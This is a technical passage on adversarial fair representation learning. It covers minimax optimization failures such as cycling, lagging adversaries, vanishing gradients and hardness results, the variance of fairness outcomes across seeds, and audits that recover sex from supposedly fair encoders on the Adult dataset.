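Minimax problems are easier to solve when the objective is convex in the encoder's parameters and concave in the adversary's. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Its graph is shaped like a bowl, so walking downhill from any starting point leads to the bottom. A concave function is an upside-down bowl, so walking uphill leads to the top. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) recall the classical result that a convex-concave problem has a solution whenever the parameters range over a closed, bounded, convex set, and that methods using only gradients can find it.

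With neural networks, neither property holds. The XOR example from the previous section shows this for the adversary. The small network there can separate the groups by adding two hidden units, max(0, z₁ + z₂) and max(0, −z₁ − z₂). Swapping the two units' weights changes the list of parameters but not the sum. Halfway between the two lists, every hidden weight is zero and the network gives everyone the same output. Along the straight line from one list to the other, the adversary's score therefore drops from perfect to chance and rises back to perfect, which is impossible for a concave function.

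The encoder's objective is not convex, even for tiny models. Suppose the encoder multiplies a single feature x by a number θ, and the adversary is a logistic regression with weight φ. The adversary's cross-entropy depends on the product θφx and is convex in θ when φ is fixed. But the encoder's objective subtracts this loss, which makes the objective concave in θ. Gradient descent then moves θ away from the maximum, towards encoders that make the current adversary confidently wrong.

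A logistic adversary trained with cross-entropy does supply the other half of the condition, since its loss is convex in its own weights.

### Cycling

Non-convexity isn't the only problem, because a game can defeat gradient steps even when it is convex for one player and concave for the other. The simplest example is

$$V(\theta,\varphi)=\theta\varphi$$

where the encoder picks θ to make V small and the adversary picks φ to make it large. Think of θ as how far men's representations lie above women's (negative if they lie below), and of φ as how strongly the adversary treats a high value as a sign of a man. The product is positive when the adversary guesses well. The solution is θ = φ = 0, because any other θ gives the adversary something to exploit.

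With step size η, the encoder moves to θ − ηφ and the adversary to φ + ηθ. If both move at once, the squared distance from the solution becomes

$$(\theta-\eta\varphi)^2+(\varphi+\eta\theta)^2=(1+\eta^2)(\theta^2+\varphi^2)$$

Each step of size 0.1 therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, or about 1.005. After 1,000 steps, the pair is about 145 times as far from the solution as it was at the start, and it has circled the solution about once every 63 steps. Smaller steps only slow the spiral, and 10,000 steps of size 0.01 still increase the distance by 65%.

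Alternating steps, in which the adversary responds to the encoder's new position instead of its old one, are more stable because they keep θ² + φ² − ηθφ constant. The pair (θ, φ) stays bounded but never reaches the solution.

Regularization can turn the spiral inward. If the producer adds 0.05θ² to the objective and subtracts 0.05φ², which penalizes both players for large values, each simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(0.99² + 0.1²), which is slightly less than 1. At this step size, the spiral would still grow with coefficients below about 0.025.

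Another remedy is the extragradient method. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial position, and then use those gradients to update from their original position. Each step requires two gradient computations.

| Method, with steps of 0.1 | Factor per step | Distance after 1,000 steps, starting from θ = 1, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | √1.01 | 145 |
| Alternating | 1 on average | between 0.97 and 1.03 |
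| Simultaneous with penalties | √0.9901 | 0.007 |
| Extragradient | √0.9901 | 0.007 |

The penalties seem to have no downside here only because the solution is at zero. A real adversary usually needs large weights to separate the groups well, so penalizing those weights makes it weaker than the strongest adversary in its family.

Quadratic penalties do not guarantee convergence in more complicated games. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) constructs a function that equals θφ with quadratic penalties near its solution, so training that starts close enough converges. Farther out, the function is shaped so that the two players cycle forever in closed loops. This happens even though the function has no other stationary point (a point where both gradients are zero) where training could get stuck. Each player's problem is also easy when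 the other player is held fixed, because the function satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition for both players. This condition requires a player's gradient to be large whenever the player is far from its best score, so the gradient can be zero only at that player's optimum. The proof covers infinitesimally small steps. Mourrat expects the result to hold for ordinary steps too, but this has not been proved.

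### An adversary that lags behind

The objective asks the encoder to minimize its worst case,

$$W(\theta)=\max_{\varphi}V(\theta,\varphi)$$

where θ and φ now stand for all the parameters of the encoder and the adversary. Computing W exactly would mean fully retraining the adversary after each of the hundreds of thousands of changes that LAFTR makes to its encoder on the Adult data, so in practice the adversary gets only one or a few gradient steps each time. (A later section covers adversaries whose best weights come from a formula.)

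With this shortcut, the encoder learns to evade the current adversary, which is still adapting to earlier encoders. This can go wrong, as it does in the alternating version of the θφ game, where training starts at θ = 1 and φ = 0. After about 16 steps, θ is close to the correct value of 0, but φ is close to 1 and pushes the encoder past it. After about 31 steps, θ is near −1 and φ is near 0. The groups are as far apart as at the start, with men now below women, but the adversary's score is about zero, which a producer who stopped training there would mistake for success.

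The obvious remedy is to let the adversary move faster than the encoder. If the adversary stays close to its optimum, the encoder's steps are approximately downhill steps on W. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, works out how much faster the adversary must move when its side of the objective satisfies the PL condition and the encoder's side is any smooth function. The required ratio of step sizes depends on the condition number κ, which compares how sharply the objective can curve with how large the gradient is guaranteed to be when the adversary is below its best score. If the adversary's steps are larger than the encoder's by a factor of order κ², training finds a point where W is nearly flat. Ha proves that with a ratio of any smaller order, training never reaches such a point in some games, whether the updates are simultaneous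 or alternating, and even with exact gradients.

The required ratio of the adversary's step size to the encoder's is on the order of 100 for κ = 10 and 10,000 for κ = 100. Raising the ratio further makes the encoder's small steps progress slowly, while the adversary's large steps amplify the noise from random batches. A producer can't calculate the right ratio from the theorem, because it leaves out constants and requires a κ that is unknown for a neural adversary. But the theorem gives little reason to expect any fixed schedule, such as the ten adversary updates per round used by Jaiswal and colleagues, to suit every dataset.

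### Two ways to lose the training signal

The encoder learns from the adversary only through the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to z. For a logistic adversary with weights w that gives probability p to a person's true group, the size of this gradient under cross-entropy is

$$(1-p)\,\lVert w\rVert$$

It vanishes if either factor does.

The weights are zero both when the adversary is stuck at chance, as in the XOR example, and when the encoder has truly hidden the group, so the signal is the same in either case.

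The other factor, 1 − p, approaches zero as the adversary's predictions become both correct and nearly certain. If every man is at z = 1 and every woman is at z = −1, an adversary with weight 1 gives each person's true group a probability p of 73%, and the encoder's training signal is 0.27. With weight 10, p is above 99.99% and the signal is below 0.0005, even though z still reveals everyone's group.

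LAFTR's L1 loss has a further weakness. With a sigmoid output, its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p:

| Probability given to the true group | Cross-entropy factor | L1 factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Under the L1 loss, the signal also fades when the adversary is confidently wrong. The same factor that weakens the signal appears in the adversary's own gradient, so the adversary is slow to correct itself. This is one reason the L1 loss can be difficult to optimize, as Madras and colleagues conceded.

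Training the adversary longer fixes the lag but worsens the second kind of vanishing gradient. Even solving the inner maximization exactly wouldn't help once the groups are fully separable with some distance between them. A small change to the encoder leaves them separable, so the best adversary's cross-entropy stays at zero and the gradient of W is zero. The brief adversary updates that cause the lag can therefore be useful early in training, when an imperfect adversary still gives the encoder a nonzero gradient.

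### Solutions, traps and saddle points

A common explanation for these failures is that the problem is non-convex and training can't solve it "because of saddle points", as Balunović and colleagues put it. This makes sense in ordinary minimization, where a saddle point is a point with zero gradient from which the loss still decreases in some direction, like a mountain pass. Because the gradient is zero there, training slows down or stalls before reaching a minimum.

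The solution of a minimax game can be a saddle point. The function θ² − φ² curves up in the encoder's direction and down in the adversary's, and neither player can improve at θ = φ = 0, so training should end there. The solution of the θφ game is also a saddle point, but simultaneous training fails because it moves away from that point. Blaming saddle points for failed training is therefore useful only if the explanation separates the stationary points that solve the game from those that don't.

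Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, ask which points should count as solutions. The traditional answer is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Jin and colleagues argue that this suits games in which both players choose at once, but that in most machine-learning applications one player chooses first and the other responds. Publishing a fair representation also follows this order, because the producer freezes the encoder before users train whatever they like against it.

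The order matters in a small game that Daskalakis and colleagues use to show that Nash equilibria may not exist:

$$V(\theta,\varphi)=(\theta-\varphi)^2,\qquad \theta,\varphi\in[0,1]$$

The encoder tries to minimize its distance from the adversary while the adversary tries to maximize it, so one of them can always improve by moving. If the encoder has to choose first, however, the game has a solution at θ = 1/2, because any other θ would give the adversary a higher payoff. The adversary then moves to either endpoint, and the value of the game is 1/4.

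Gradient training moves away from this answer even if it starts there. With the adversary at 0, gradient descent moves the encoder from 1/2 towards 0. The adversary's gradient points below 0, which is outside its allowed range, so the adversary stays at 0. Both end up at 0, where V and both gradients are 0. Yet W(0) is 1, the worst value possible, because an adversary that jumped to 1 would score 1. Training has moved from the best encoder to one of the two worst, while the adversary's score fell from 1/4 to 0. The end point isn't a saddle point either, because V is never negative and so is at its minimum there.

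Jin and colleagues define a local minimax point to describe the solutions worth finding. At such a point, the adversary is at a local maximum against the current encoder, and no small change to the encoder lowers the value once the adversary has made its best nearby reply. The range of replies that count as nearby shrinks to zero as the encoder's change does. Their example is the origin of −θ² + 5θφ − φ², which the encoder minimizes over θ and the adversary maximizes over φ. If the adversary stayed at φ = 0, the encoder could lower the value from 0 to −0.01 by moving to θ = 0.1, so the origin isn't a Nash equilibrium. But the adversary would reply with φ = 0.25 and raise the value to about 0.05. The origin is a local minimax point because the encoder ends up worse off by moving.

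Jin and colleagues prove that when the adversary's steps are far larger than the encoder's, the stable points of gradient training are the local minimax points, apart from some degenerate cases. Training may still cycle without settling at any of them. A local minimax point guarantees only that no similar adversary does better, so a very different adversary from the same family might still recover the sensitive attribute.

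Saddle points are therefore at most part of the explanation. Some stationary points trap training, such as the one in the XOR example where all of a neural adversary's weights are zero. But training fails in the θφ game without any trap, and in the (θ − φ)² game it ends at a minimum of the objective. Balunović and colleagues support their account with repeated runs whose results differed widely (the next section gives the numbers), but cycling, a lagging adversary or a lost signal could have produced the same variation.

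### Hardness in the worst case

Complexity theory limits what any algorithm can guarantee, even if a better one might avoid all these failures. The results below concern the modest goal of finding an approximate stationary point, where neither player can gain more than a small amount ε by following its gradient. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, note that every local minimax point and every local Nash equilibrium is stationary, so these solutions are at least as hard to find as stationary points.

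When minimizing a function, gradient descent reaches an ε-approximate stationary point in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², regardless of the number of parameters. Minimax problems can be much harder. Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2020 that an algorithm that can only query the objective's value and gradient may need a number of queries exponential in the number of parameters.

An earlier hardness proof relied on constraints under which each player's permitted moves depend on the other's position. It therefore did not cover an encoder and an adversary, which have separate parameters that don't restrict each other. In February 2026, Bernasconi and Castiglioni showed in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is PPAD-hard even when each player's constraints are independent of the other's. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have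 a solution but for which no fast general algorithm is known. Its best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium.

In May 2026, Bernasconi and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound on queries for the same setting. The bound needs no unproven assumption and holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing time between queries. In October, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) considered the game in which each player chooses only one number. Any deterministic algorithm still needs on the order of 1/√ε queries to reach accuracy ε in the worst case, so a hundred times more accuracy takes ten times as many queries. By contrast, bisection can minimize a smooth function of one variable with only a few extra queries for each additional digit of accuracy.

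Bernasconi and Castiglioni point to the lack of a potential function to explain these difficulties. They find non-convexity an unsatisfactory explanation because stationary points are easy to find in non-convex minimization. In minimization, every step can lower the objective, so training never returns to a point it has left. In a game, the adversary's steps raise the objective again, and no other quantity is sure to fall, so training can cycle.

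These theorems rely on worst cases constructed to prove hardness. Bernasconi and Castiglioni, for example, encode a logic circuit in the objective. Each node of the circuit is a group of paired variables, with each player controlling one variable in each pair. The node counts as 1 when the paired values are far apart and 0 when they are close. Nothing suggests that census records produce such an objective. The theorems mean that no training method can be guaranteed to work for all smooth games, but a method may still work well on a particular dataset.

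### Restricted games that can be solved

Guarantees exist for games with more structure, and most of that structure has to be on the adversary's side. The table combines the account of Bernasconi and colleagues with Ha's result for PL games.

| Encoder's side | Adversary's side | What algorithms can find |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Concave | A global solution, at a cost that grows slowly with the accuracy required |
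| Any smooth function | Concave | A local solution, at a cost polynomial in 1/ε and the number of parameters |
| Any smooth function | PL condition | A point where W is nearly flat, in about κ²/ε² steps with exact gradients |
| Any smooth function | Any smooth function | Nothing in general without exponential cost in the worst case |

A logistic adversary with cross-entropy loss belongs in the second row, so a producer can make the game solvable by choosing one. This choice widens the family gap, as the XOR example showed. With LAFTR's L1 loss, the same adversary's objective is no longer concave, so the guarantee no longer holds.

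For the case in the third row, some algorithms do better than plain gradient steps. Ha compares plain gradient steps with Smoothed-AGDA, a 2022 method that keeps the encoder's parameters close to a running average of their past values. With exact gradients, the bound on computation grows with κ for Smoothed-AGDA instead of κ². The bound on the extra computation needed for noisy gradients grows with κ² instead of κ⁴. If κ is 100, the Smoothed-AGDA bounds are smaller by factors of about 100 and 10,000, respectively.

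Dong, Yao and Zhang published the newest positive result in September 2026, in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, which lists fair representation learning among the applications of minimax optimization. Their method turns the game into a minimization by adding to the objective a penalty that is zero exactly when the adversary's gradient is zero, then running descent on both players' parameters at once. This restores a quantity that falls at every step, so the method can't cycle. It reaches an ε-stationary point in about 1/ε² gradient computations, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the rate for ordinary minimization.

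The hardness theorems do not rule out this result because of its assumptions. Training must stay in a bounded region, and the adversary's gradient must change in proportion to its parameters near its stationary points. The second condition holds if the objective has no flat direction in the adversary's parameters at those points. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, input), generally do have flat directions, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Extending the result to these networks would require another argument or a penalty on their weights.

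The guarantee is also weak for fairness because it doesn't require the adversary to perform well. In Dong and colleagues' own example, the adversary scores 0 at a stationary point where its best possible score is 12.5, so an encoder trained to such a point may not have hidden any information about the sensitive attribute.

### A convergence theorem for fair contrastive learning

In *Provable Optimization for Adversarial Fair Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for a method designed specifically for fair representations. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels by making the representations of two altered copies of the same image similar and those of different images dissimilar. Qi and colleagues add an adversary that guesses the sensitive attribute, which needs to be recorded for only a small share of the images.

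SoFCLR updates the adversary once for each encoder update. The contrastive loss compares every image with all the others, so a small batch gives a biased estimate of its gradient. SoFCLR corrects for this by keeping a running average for each image. By the theorem, the algorithm finds an encoder at which the expected squared gradient of W is at most ε², in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε⁴. Halving ε thus takes 16 times as many steps, the same rate as for ordinary non-convex training with noisy gradients.

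Several assumptions are routine: W is smooth, the encoder's outputs are bounded, and the gradient noise has limited variance. The step sizes are also tied together, with the encoder's smaller than the adversary's, and the proof starts from an adversary that has already had several steps of training. The demanding assumption is one-point strong convexity of the adversary's loss. If F is the adversary's expected log-likelihood and φ* is the best adversary nearest to φ, then for every encoder and every φ,

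$$(\varphi^*-\varphi)\cdot\nabla_{\varphi}F\;\ge\;\lambda\,\lVert\varphi^*-\varphi\rVert^2$$

for some λ > 0. In words, the adversary's gradient always leads towards a best adversary, and more strongly the farther away it is. Part of the bound on the number of steps grows with 1/λ³, so halving λ makes that part eight times larger.

Qi and colleagues cite a proof that wide neural networks satisfy the condition, which is much weaker than strong concavity but still excludes most of the difficulties described above. When it holds, an adversary can't be stuck at chance while a better one exists in its family, because its gradient would be zero and the inequality would fail. The condition also fails for cross-entropy when the groups are fully separable, since larger weights always reduce the loss and no best adversary exists. With the simplest adversary they propose, a single softmax layer, the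 condition can hold only within a limited distance of the optimum, because the left side of the inequality grows at most in proportion to that distance and the right side grows with its square.

The theorem guarantees only that the algorithm finds a point where W is nearly flat, so it doesn't show that the representation is fair. Qi and colleagues prove separately that the encoder hides the attribute completely at the global optimum of the adversarial term if both networks have enough capacity, but the algorithm may stop far from that optimum. W is also a maximum over only the chosen adversary family, so the gap between that family and all possible adversaries remains.

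Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, show that much unfairness can remain after adversarial training. The task was to predict whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Sex was recorded for 5% of the training images. A linear classifier trained on SoFCLR's representation had a demographic parity gap of 36.5 percentage points, averaged over four runs, compared with 44.5 points for the same kind of contrastive training without an adversary. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.0% with the adversary and 80.5% without it. Qi and colleagues had tuned each method to stay within about one point of a standard classifier's accuracy, so part of the remaining gap reflects that choice rather than a failure to converge.

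## Repeated runs of the same training

The demographic parity gap that remained on CelebA came partly from a decision to keep accuracy high, so it doesn't show how often training fails. In 2021, Balunović and colleagues avoided this problem by using an artificial dataset on which an encoder can hide the group completely and still let users predict the label. They ran adversarial training 100 times with different random seeds, and training rarely found such an encoder.

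### A dataset with a perfect answer

Each person in the dataset has two features, x₁ and x₂. The people form four round clusters, and within a cluster each feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1. Each group splits evenly between two clusters. The label y is 1 when the two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise.

| Centre of the cluster | Group | Usual label | Centre after the sign flip |
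|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (−3, 3) | 0 | 0 | (−3, 3) |
| (−3, −3) | 1 | 1 | (3, 3) |
| (3, −3) | 1 | 0 | (−3, 3) |

The raw data reveal the group almost perfectly, because nearly everyone in group 0 has a positive x₂ and nearly everyone in group 1 has a negative one. The ratio of the two groups' densities is

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)}=e^{6x_2}$$

so the optimal adversary only has to check the sign of x₂. It makes a mistake when someone's x₂ is more than three standard deviations from the cluster's centre, on the side towards zero. This happens to about one person in 740, which gives the adversary an accuracy of 99.9%. The statistical distance Δ is 0.997.

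Suppose the encoder reverses the sign of both features for everyone in group 1, which Balunović et al. write as f(x, a) = (−1)ᵃx. Group 1's clusters then land exactly on group 0's, as the last column of the table shows. The two distributions become identical, so Δ is 0 and no adversary can do better than guessing. The label can still be predicted, because reversing both signs doesn't change whether they agree. A user who predicts y = 1 whenever z₁ is positive is right for 99.9% of people.

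Another perfect encoder would output only the label, which doesn't reveal the group because exactly half of each group has y = 1. This encoder wouldn't need the sensitive attribute as an input. Either encoder allows a classification loss close to zero while leaving the adversary at chance, so the producer doesn't have to trade accuracy against fairness, whatever the value of γ.

### The 100 runs

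A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights of the networks and the order of the training records. With a different seed, the same program starts from different weights and may produce different trained networks.

Balunović and colleagues measured how often an adversary could recover the sensitive attribute from the representation that each seed produced. They plotted these rates on a scale from 50% (guessing) to 100%. They call the training unstable and write that it "rarely results in truly fair representations". They don't say in the text how many runs succeeded or which adversary they used to measure recovery. Not knowing the adversary matters less than it might, because a weak one could only have made the training look better than it was.

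Fair normalizing flows, a method proposed by the same researchers that learns a separate invertible encoder for each group, reliably hid the group on the same example. *Encoding Sensitive Data with Guarantees* (Balunović, 2022) presents the sign flip as the motivation for this method, so the example suits it, and the comparison is weak evidence of how the two methods would rank elsewhere. The result does confirm that training can solve the problem.

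It is tempting to read the spread between seeds as pure optimization failure (the previous section described how training can cycle, lag or lose its signal). But a limited adversary family can also produce a spread, even if every run reaches the lowest possible value of the objective. Suppose the adversary is a logistic regression, and the encoder moves the clusters as follows:

| Group | Label 1 | Label 0 |
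|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 3) | (−3, −3) |
| 1 | (3, −3) | (−3, 3) |

The sign of z₁ still gives the label. The groups now form the XOR pattern, from which the best-fitting logistic regression cannot predict the group, so the training objective is as low as it is for the sign flip. One seed might lead to the sign flip and another to this arrangement, and the training scores would not distinguish them. The 100 runs show that the outcome depends on the seed, but not how much of the failure comes from the optimization gap and how much from the family gap.

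### LAFTR on the Adult dataset

With real data, a producer also has to choose an optimizer, a learning rate and the weight γ. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric*, tested how these choices affect LAFTR on the Adult data. They compared LAFTR with their own method, whose adversary is a single sigmoid unit.

Kim's group ran both methods with two learning rates and two optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. For each combination, they tried a range of values for γ and drew the Pareto front, which connects the results that no other result beats on both accuracy and the demographic parity gap. With Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter, LAFTR's front was quite different at the two learning rates. The sigmoid method's fronts stayed stable.

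A Pareto front leaves out bad results by construction, so even LAFTR's best results depended on the learning rate here. Kim's group also plotted the results for every value of γ, including the bad ones. LAFTR had many bad solutions, whereas the sigmoid method's results changed smoothly with γ. If a small increase in γ can lead to a bad solution, a producer can't find a good setting by gradually increasing γ to get more fairness.

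Each result in the paper is an average of five runs, and the error bars on this plot are standard errors. A producer publishes only one encoder, so the relevant spread is the standard deviation across runs, which is √5, or about 2.2, times the standard error.

Kim and colleagues also changed the number of dimensions in the representation, and LAFTR was again the more sensitive method. They suggest that the sigmoid method is more stable partly because its simpler adversary makes bad local minima less likely. That is plausible, but their tests change the loss and the adversary together, so they can't isolate the cause.

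On the Adult data, the sigmoid method was also more stable than the variational fair autoencoder, which trains no adversary and instead reduces the distance between groups with a fixed statistical formula. So removing the adversary doesn't by itself make training more reliable, and training with a small adversary can be fairly stable. However, the stability tests measured the parity gap of ordinary classifiers, and a classifier can have a small, stable gap even if someone else could recover sex from the representation it uses.

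LAFTR's reputation for instability affected later comparisons. In 2023, Jovanović and colleagues moved its results from their main plots to an appendix because of "stability issues", citing Gupta's and Kim's groups. This is a reasonable way to keep a plot readable, but readers who look only at the main plots see only the adversarial methods that trained well enough to include.

### Newer results

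*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) includes a newer test of adversarial debiasing on the Adult data. Adversarial debiasing is a related technique that usually gives the adversary a classifier's prediction instead of a representation. The paper proposes a regularizer, a penalty that measures the difference between groups directly, and compares it with adversarial debiasing and with an older penalty on the demographic parity gap. All figures below are percentages or percentage points.

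| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 16.3 ± 7.5 | 14.2 ± 8.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 82.4 ± 0.4 | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 20.2 ± 1.1 |
| Cauchy–Schwarz penalty | 83.0 ± 0.5 | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

The paper attributes the adversary's higher variance in accuracy to the difficulty of optimizing adversarial objectives. The variation in fairness is much larger. If 7.5 is a standard deviation and the results are roughly normal, about one run in six has a parity gap below 9 points and another one in six has a gap above 23. Some of these debiased classifiers would therefore be further from parity than perfect predictions on the Adult data, which have a gap of nearly 20 points.

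Like Kim's group, the authors compared the adversary with their own method, and they may have tuned the adversary less carefully. Still, the result agrees with the 2021 and 2022 experiments. A producer who ran adversarial debiasing once could report almost any gap, from a negligible one to one larger than perfect prediction would produce.

The random seed can change a model's fairness even when training involves no adversary. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted language models to speech and found that changing the seed affected most of its fairness measures more than changing the audio compression by a factor of 2.7. All runs started from the same weights, so the differences came from other random choices during training. A larger and more varied training set reduced the effect but did not remove it.

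*FairReL* (2026), a fair-representation method for detecting deepfakes, had standard deviations of at most 0.6 points on its fairness measures over three seeds. Three runs are enough to show that a method's results don't vary widely every time, but not to rule out occasional failures. If one run in five fails, all three will succeed about half the time.

### Separating seeds, settings and data

These experiments changed different things, and their spreads aren't interchangeable. Suppose a producer fixes the settings and writes u for the unfairness of a run, s for the seed and d for the sample of training data. The variance of u then has two parts:

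$$\mathrm{Var}(u)=\mathbb{E}_d\big[\mathrm{Var}_s(u\mid d)\big]+\mathrm{Var}_d\big(\mathbb{E}_s[u\mid d]\big)$$

The first part is the average variation between seeds on the same data. The second is the variation between data samples after averaging over seeds. A producer can learn about the first part by retraining, but needs new or resampled data to learn about the second.

*FairReL* used the same data for every run, so its standard deviations measure only variation between seeds. The 100 runs on the Gaussian clusters also changed the seed, but because those data are artificial, the seed may determine which points the program draws as well as how it trains. Redrawing the points should matter little, since the clusters are so simple and well separated.

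Kim's first test changed the optimizer and the learning rate, and the second changed γ. People choose these settings, so the spread in results depends on which values they try, and there is no natural variance to calculate. A test over settings is also easy to confuse with a test over seeds. If a producer trains once at each of ten learning rates, the best result may be due more to its seed than to its learning rate. Averaging five runs per setting, as Kim's group did, reduces this problem.

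Luo and colleagues instead resampled the training data in 20 runs of their method, which a later section covers. If the seed changes along with the data, the spread across runs includes both parts of the formula. Separating them requires several seeds on each of several samples. Five seeds on each of ten samples, for example, would take 50 runs at every setting.

### Choosing the best run

The natural response to unstable training is to tune carefully, train many times and keep the best encoder. The computation is often manageable because encoders for tabular data are small. Even if only one run in 20 produces an encoder that hides group membership, 59 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.

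*AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning*, part of the documentation for the open-source fair machine learning toolkit Fairlearn, gives practical advice of this kind. It calls adversarial learning "inherently difficult" and warns of mode collapse on the Adult data, in which the classifier gives nearly everyone the same answer. It recommends training slowly, keeping the two losses balanced, tracking validation accuracy and using networks with one hidden layer. Following such advice probably prevents many of the worst runs.

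But the training adversary's score can't identify the best run. Suppose that in one run on the Adult data, the adversary has learned nothing and predicts "man" for everybody. Its discrepancy is exactly 0, whatever the representation contains. In a second run, the encoder has completely hidden sex, and the adversary predicts "man" at random half the time. On a test set of about 10,160 men and 4,900 women, its discrepancy would average about 0.7 points by chance alone. A producer who picks the lowest score therefore picks the run whose adversary failed. More runs make this problem worse because they give an adversary more chances to fail.

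The downstream classifier's own parity gap is a more reliable score, but it covers only that classifier. In their experiments with a known label, Kim and colleagues kept the networks with the highest validation accuracy minus parity gap. On the Gaussian clusters, this rule gives an encoder that does nothing the same maximum score as the best encoder. A classifier trained on the raw data can predict the label perfectly by checking whether the signs agree, and its parity gap is 0 because half of each group has y = 1. Yet another user could read the group from x₂ with 99.9% accuracy.

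Even this check is impossible when no label is available. For those experiments, Kim's group kept the encoder and decoder with the lowest validation loss. The objective they minimized combines the reconstruction error with the adversary's term, so a low value can again come from a weak adversary.

A score can also make the classifier it measures look fairer than it is. Fairlearn's example uses one fixed seed and stops training once the parity gap is below 3 points, accuracy exceeds 80% and the classifier predicts each outcome for at least 1% of people. The gap was 0.35 points at the last check but 3.3 points on the test set, where the classifier predicted a high income for 10.2% of men and 6.8% of women.

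In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, conventional validation identified the seeds with unstable performance but not those with unstable fairness. The paper studied speech models trained without an adversary, so the finding may not carry over exactly to adversarial training, but it is a reason not to assume that a run with normal accuracy has normal fairness.

A better procedure is to freeze each encoder, train new test adversaries against it, and choose the encoder whose strongest test adversary does worst. Sampling error is manageable. With 3,500 people from each group, the 95% margin grows from about 5 points for one measurement to about 7 if the producer tests one adversary on each of 100 encoders and wants all 100 measurements to fall within the margin at once. But more runs or a larger test set would not reveal what the test adversaries cannot detect.

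## Recovering the attribute from tabular representations with other adversaries

A producer who compares encoders by training new adversaries against them must choose which adversaries to use. Two research groups ran such attacks on the Adult data in 2021 and 2022, and recovered sex from representations that had seemed to hide it. In the most extreme case, recovery rose from 50% to 85%. Only one of the successes came from using a larger network. In the others, rescaling the representation was enough, and the attacking network was no more complex than the training adversary.

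### How the test works

The producer freezes the encoder and then attacks its output, much as a malicious user would.

1. Encode three separate sets of people: one to train test adversaries, one to choose among them and one for the final score.
2. Preprocess z in the ways a user might.
3. Train several new models to predict the sensitive attribute from z, some from the training family and some from outside it, giving both groups equal weight.
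4. Pick the best model on the second set and report its balanced accuracy on the third.

The third set matters because the best of 20 adversaries on any one sample scores well partly by luck. Preprocessing is also easy to overlook. Madras's group did not allow it, but Gupta and colleagues did in their 2021 experiments because rescaling each column is a routine step before training a classifier.

It is also safer to train the test adversary on people whose records were not used to train the encoder. An encoder may match the two groups more closely on its training records than on new ones. An adversary trained on those same records then has little chance to learn the difference that remains in new records. Gupta's group used the test set only for the final evaluation and the training set for every other step, so their attacks may understate what a user with fresh data could do.

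### Attacks on three encoders

Balunović and colleagues tested LAFTR, MaxEnt-ARL (which pushes the adversary's output towards 50%) and adversarial forgetting (which masks the parts of a representation that reveal the attribute) against adversaries from inside and outside the family used in training. The first two columns of numbers below are their results on Adult. The other two convert the results for outside adversaries into discrepancies, in percentage points, under two readings of the percentages, which the next subsection explains.

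| Method | Recovery inside the family | Recovery outside the family | Outside discrepancy if accuracy is balanced | Outside discrepancy if accuracy is plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAFTR | 72.05% | 84.58% | 69 | 53 to 77 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 50.00% | 85.18% | 70 | 55 to 78 |
| Adversarial forgetting | 66.68% | 74.50% | 49 | 22 to 62 |

LAFTR's encoder was trained against networks with one hidden layer of 8 units. The outside attacker had three hidden layers of 200 units each. If z has eight components, as in the original LAFTR experiments on Adult, the outside attacker has 82,401 parameters and each training adversary has 81.

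A new adversary of the original size reached 72.05%, which is high for an encoder that is supposed to hide sex. A producer who retrained the small network against the frozen encoder would have seen this part of the leak but missed the rise from 72% to 85%.

MaxEnt-ARL appears to hide the attribute perfectly when tested with adversaries from the fixed family, but it leaks the most of the three methods when tested with adversaries outside it. A producer who ranked the methods using only adversaries from the family would therefore have chosen MaxEnt-ARL.

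### Plain or balanced accuracy

The results table has no label showing whether it reports plain or balanced accuracy, and the two can differ widely. In the Adult test set, 67.4% of people belong to one group, so a constant guess scores 67.4% on plain accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy. Another table in the same paper reports balanced accuracy. In the instructions published with their code, Balunović and colleagues distinguish balanced from unbalanced accuracy for predicting the label, but don't specify which one they list for the adversary.

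MaxEnt-ARL's number looks like balanced accuracy, while adversarial forgetting's looks like plain accuracy. MaxEnt-ARL's 50.00% is exactly the balanced accuracy of an adversary that gives everyone the same answer. If it were plain accuracy, the trained adversary would have done worse than always answering "man", which would be odd. The 66.68% for adversarial forgetting is very close to the plain accuracy of always answering "man". If it were balanced accuracy, it would mean a discrepancy of 33 points, which is a substantial leak.

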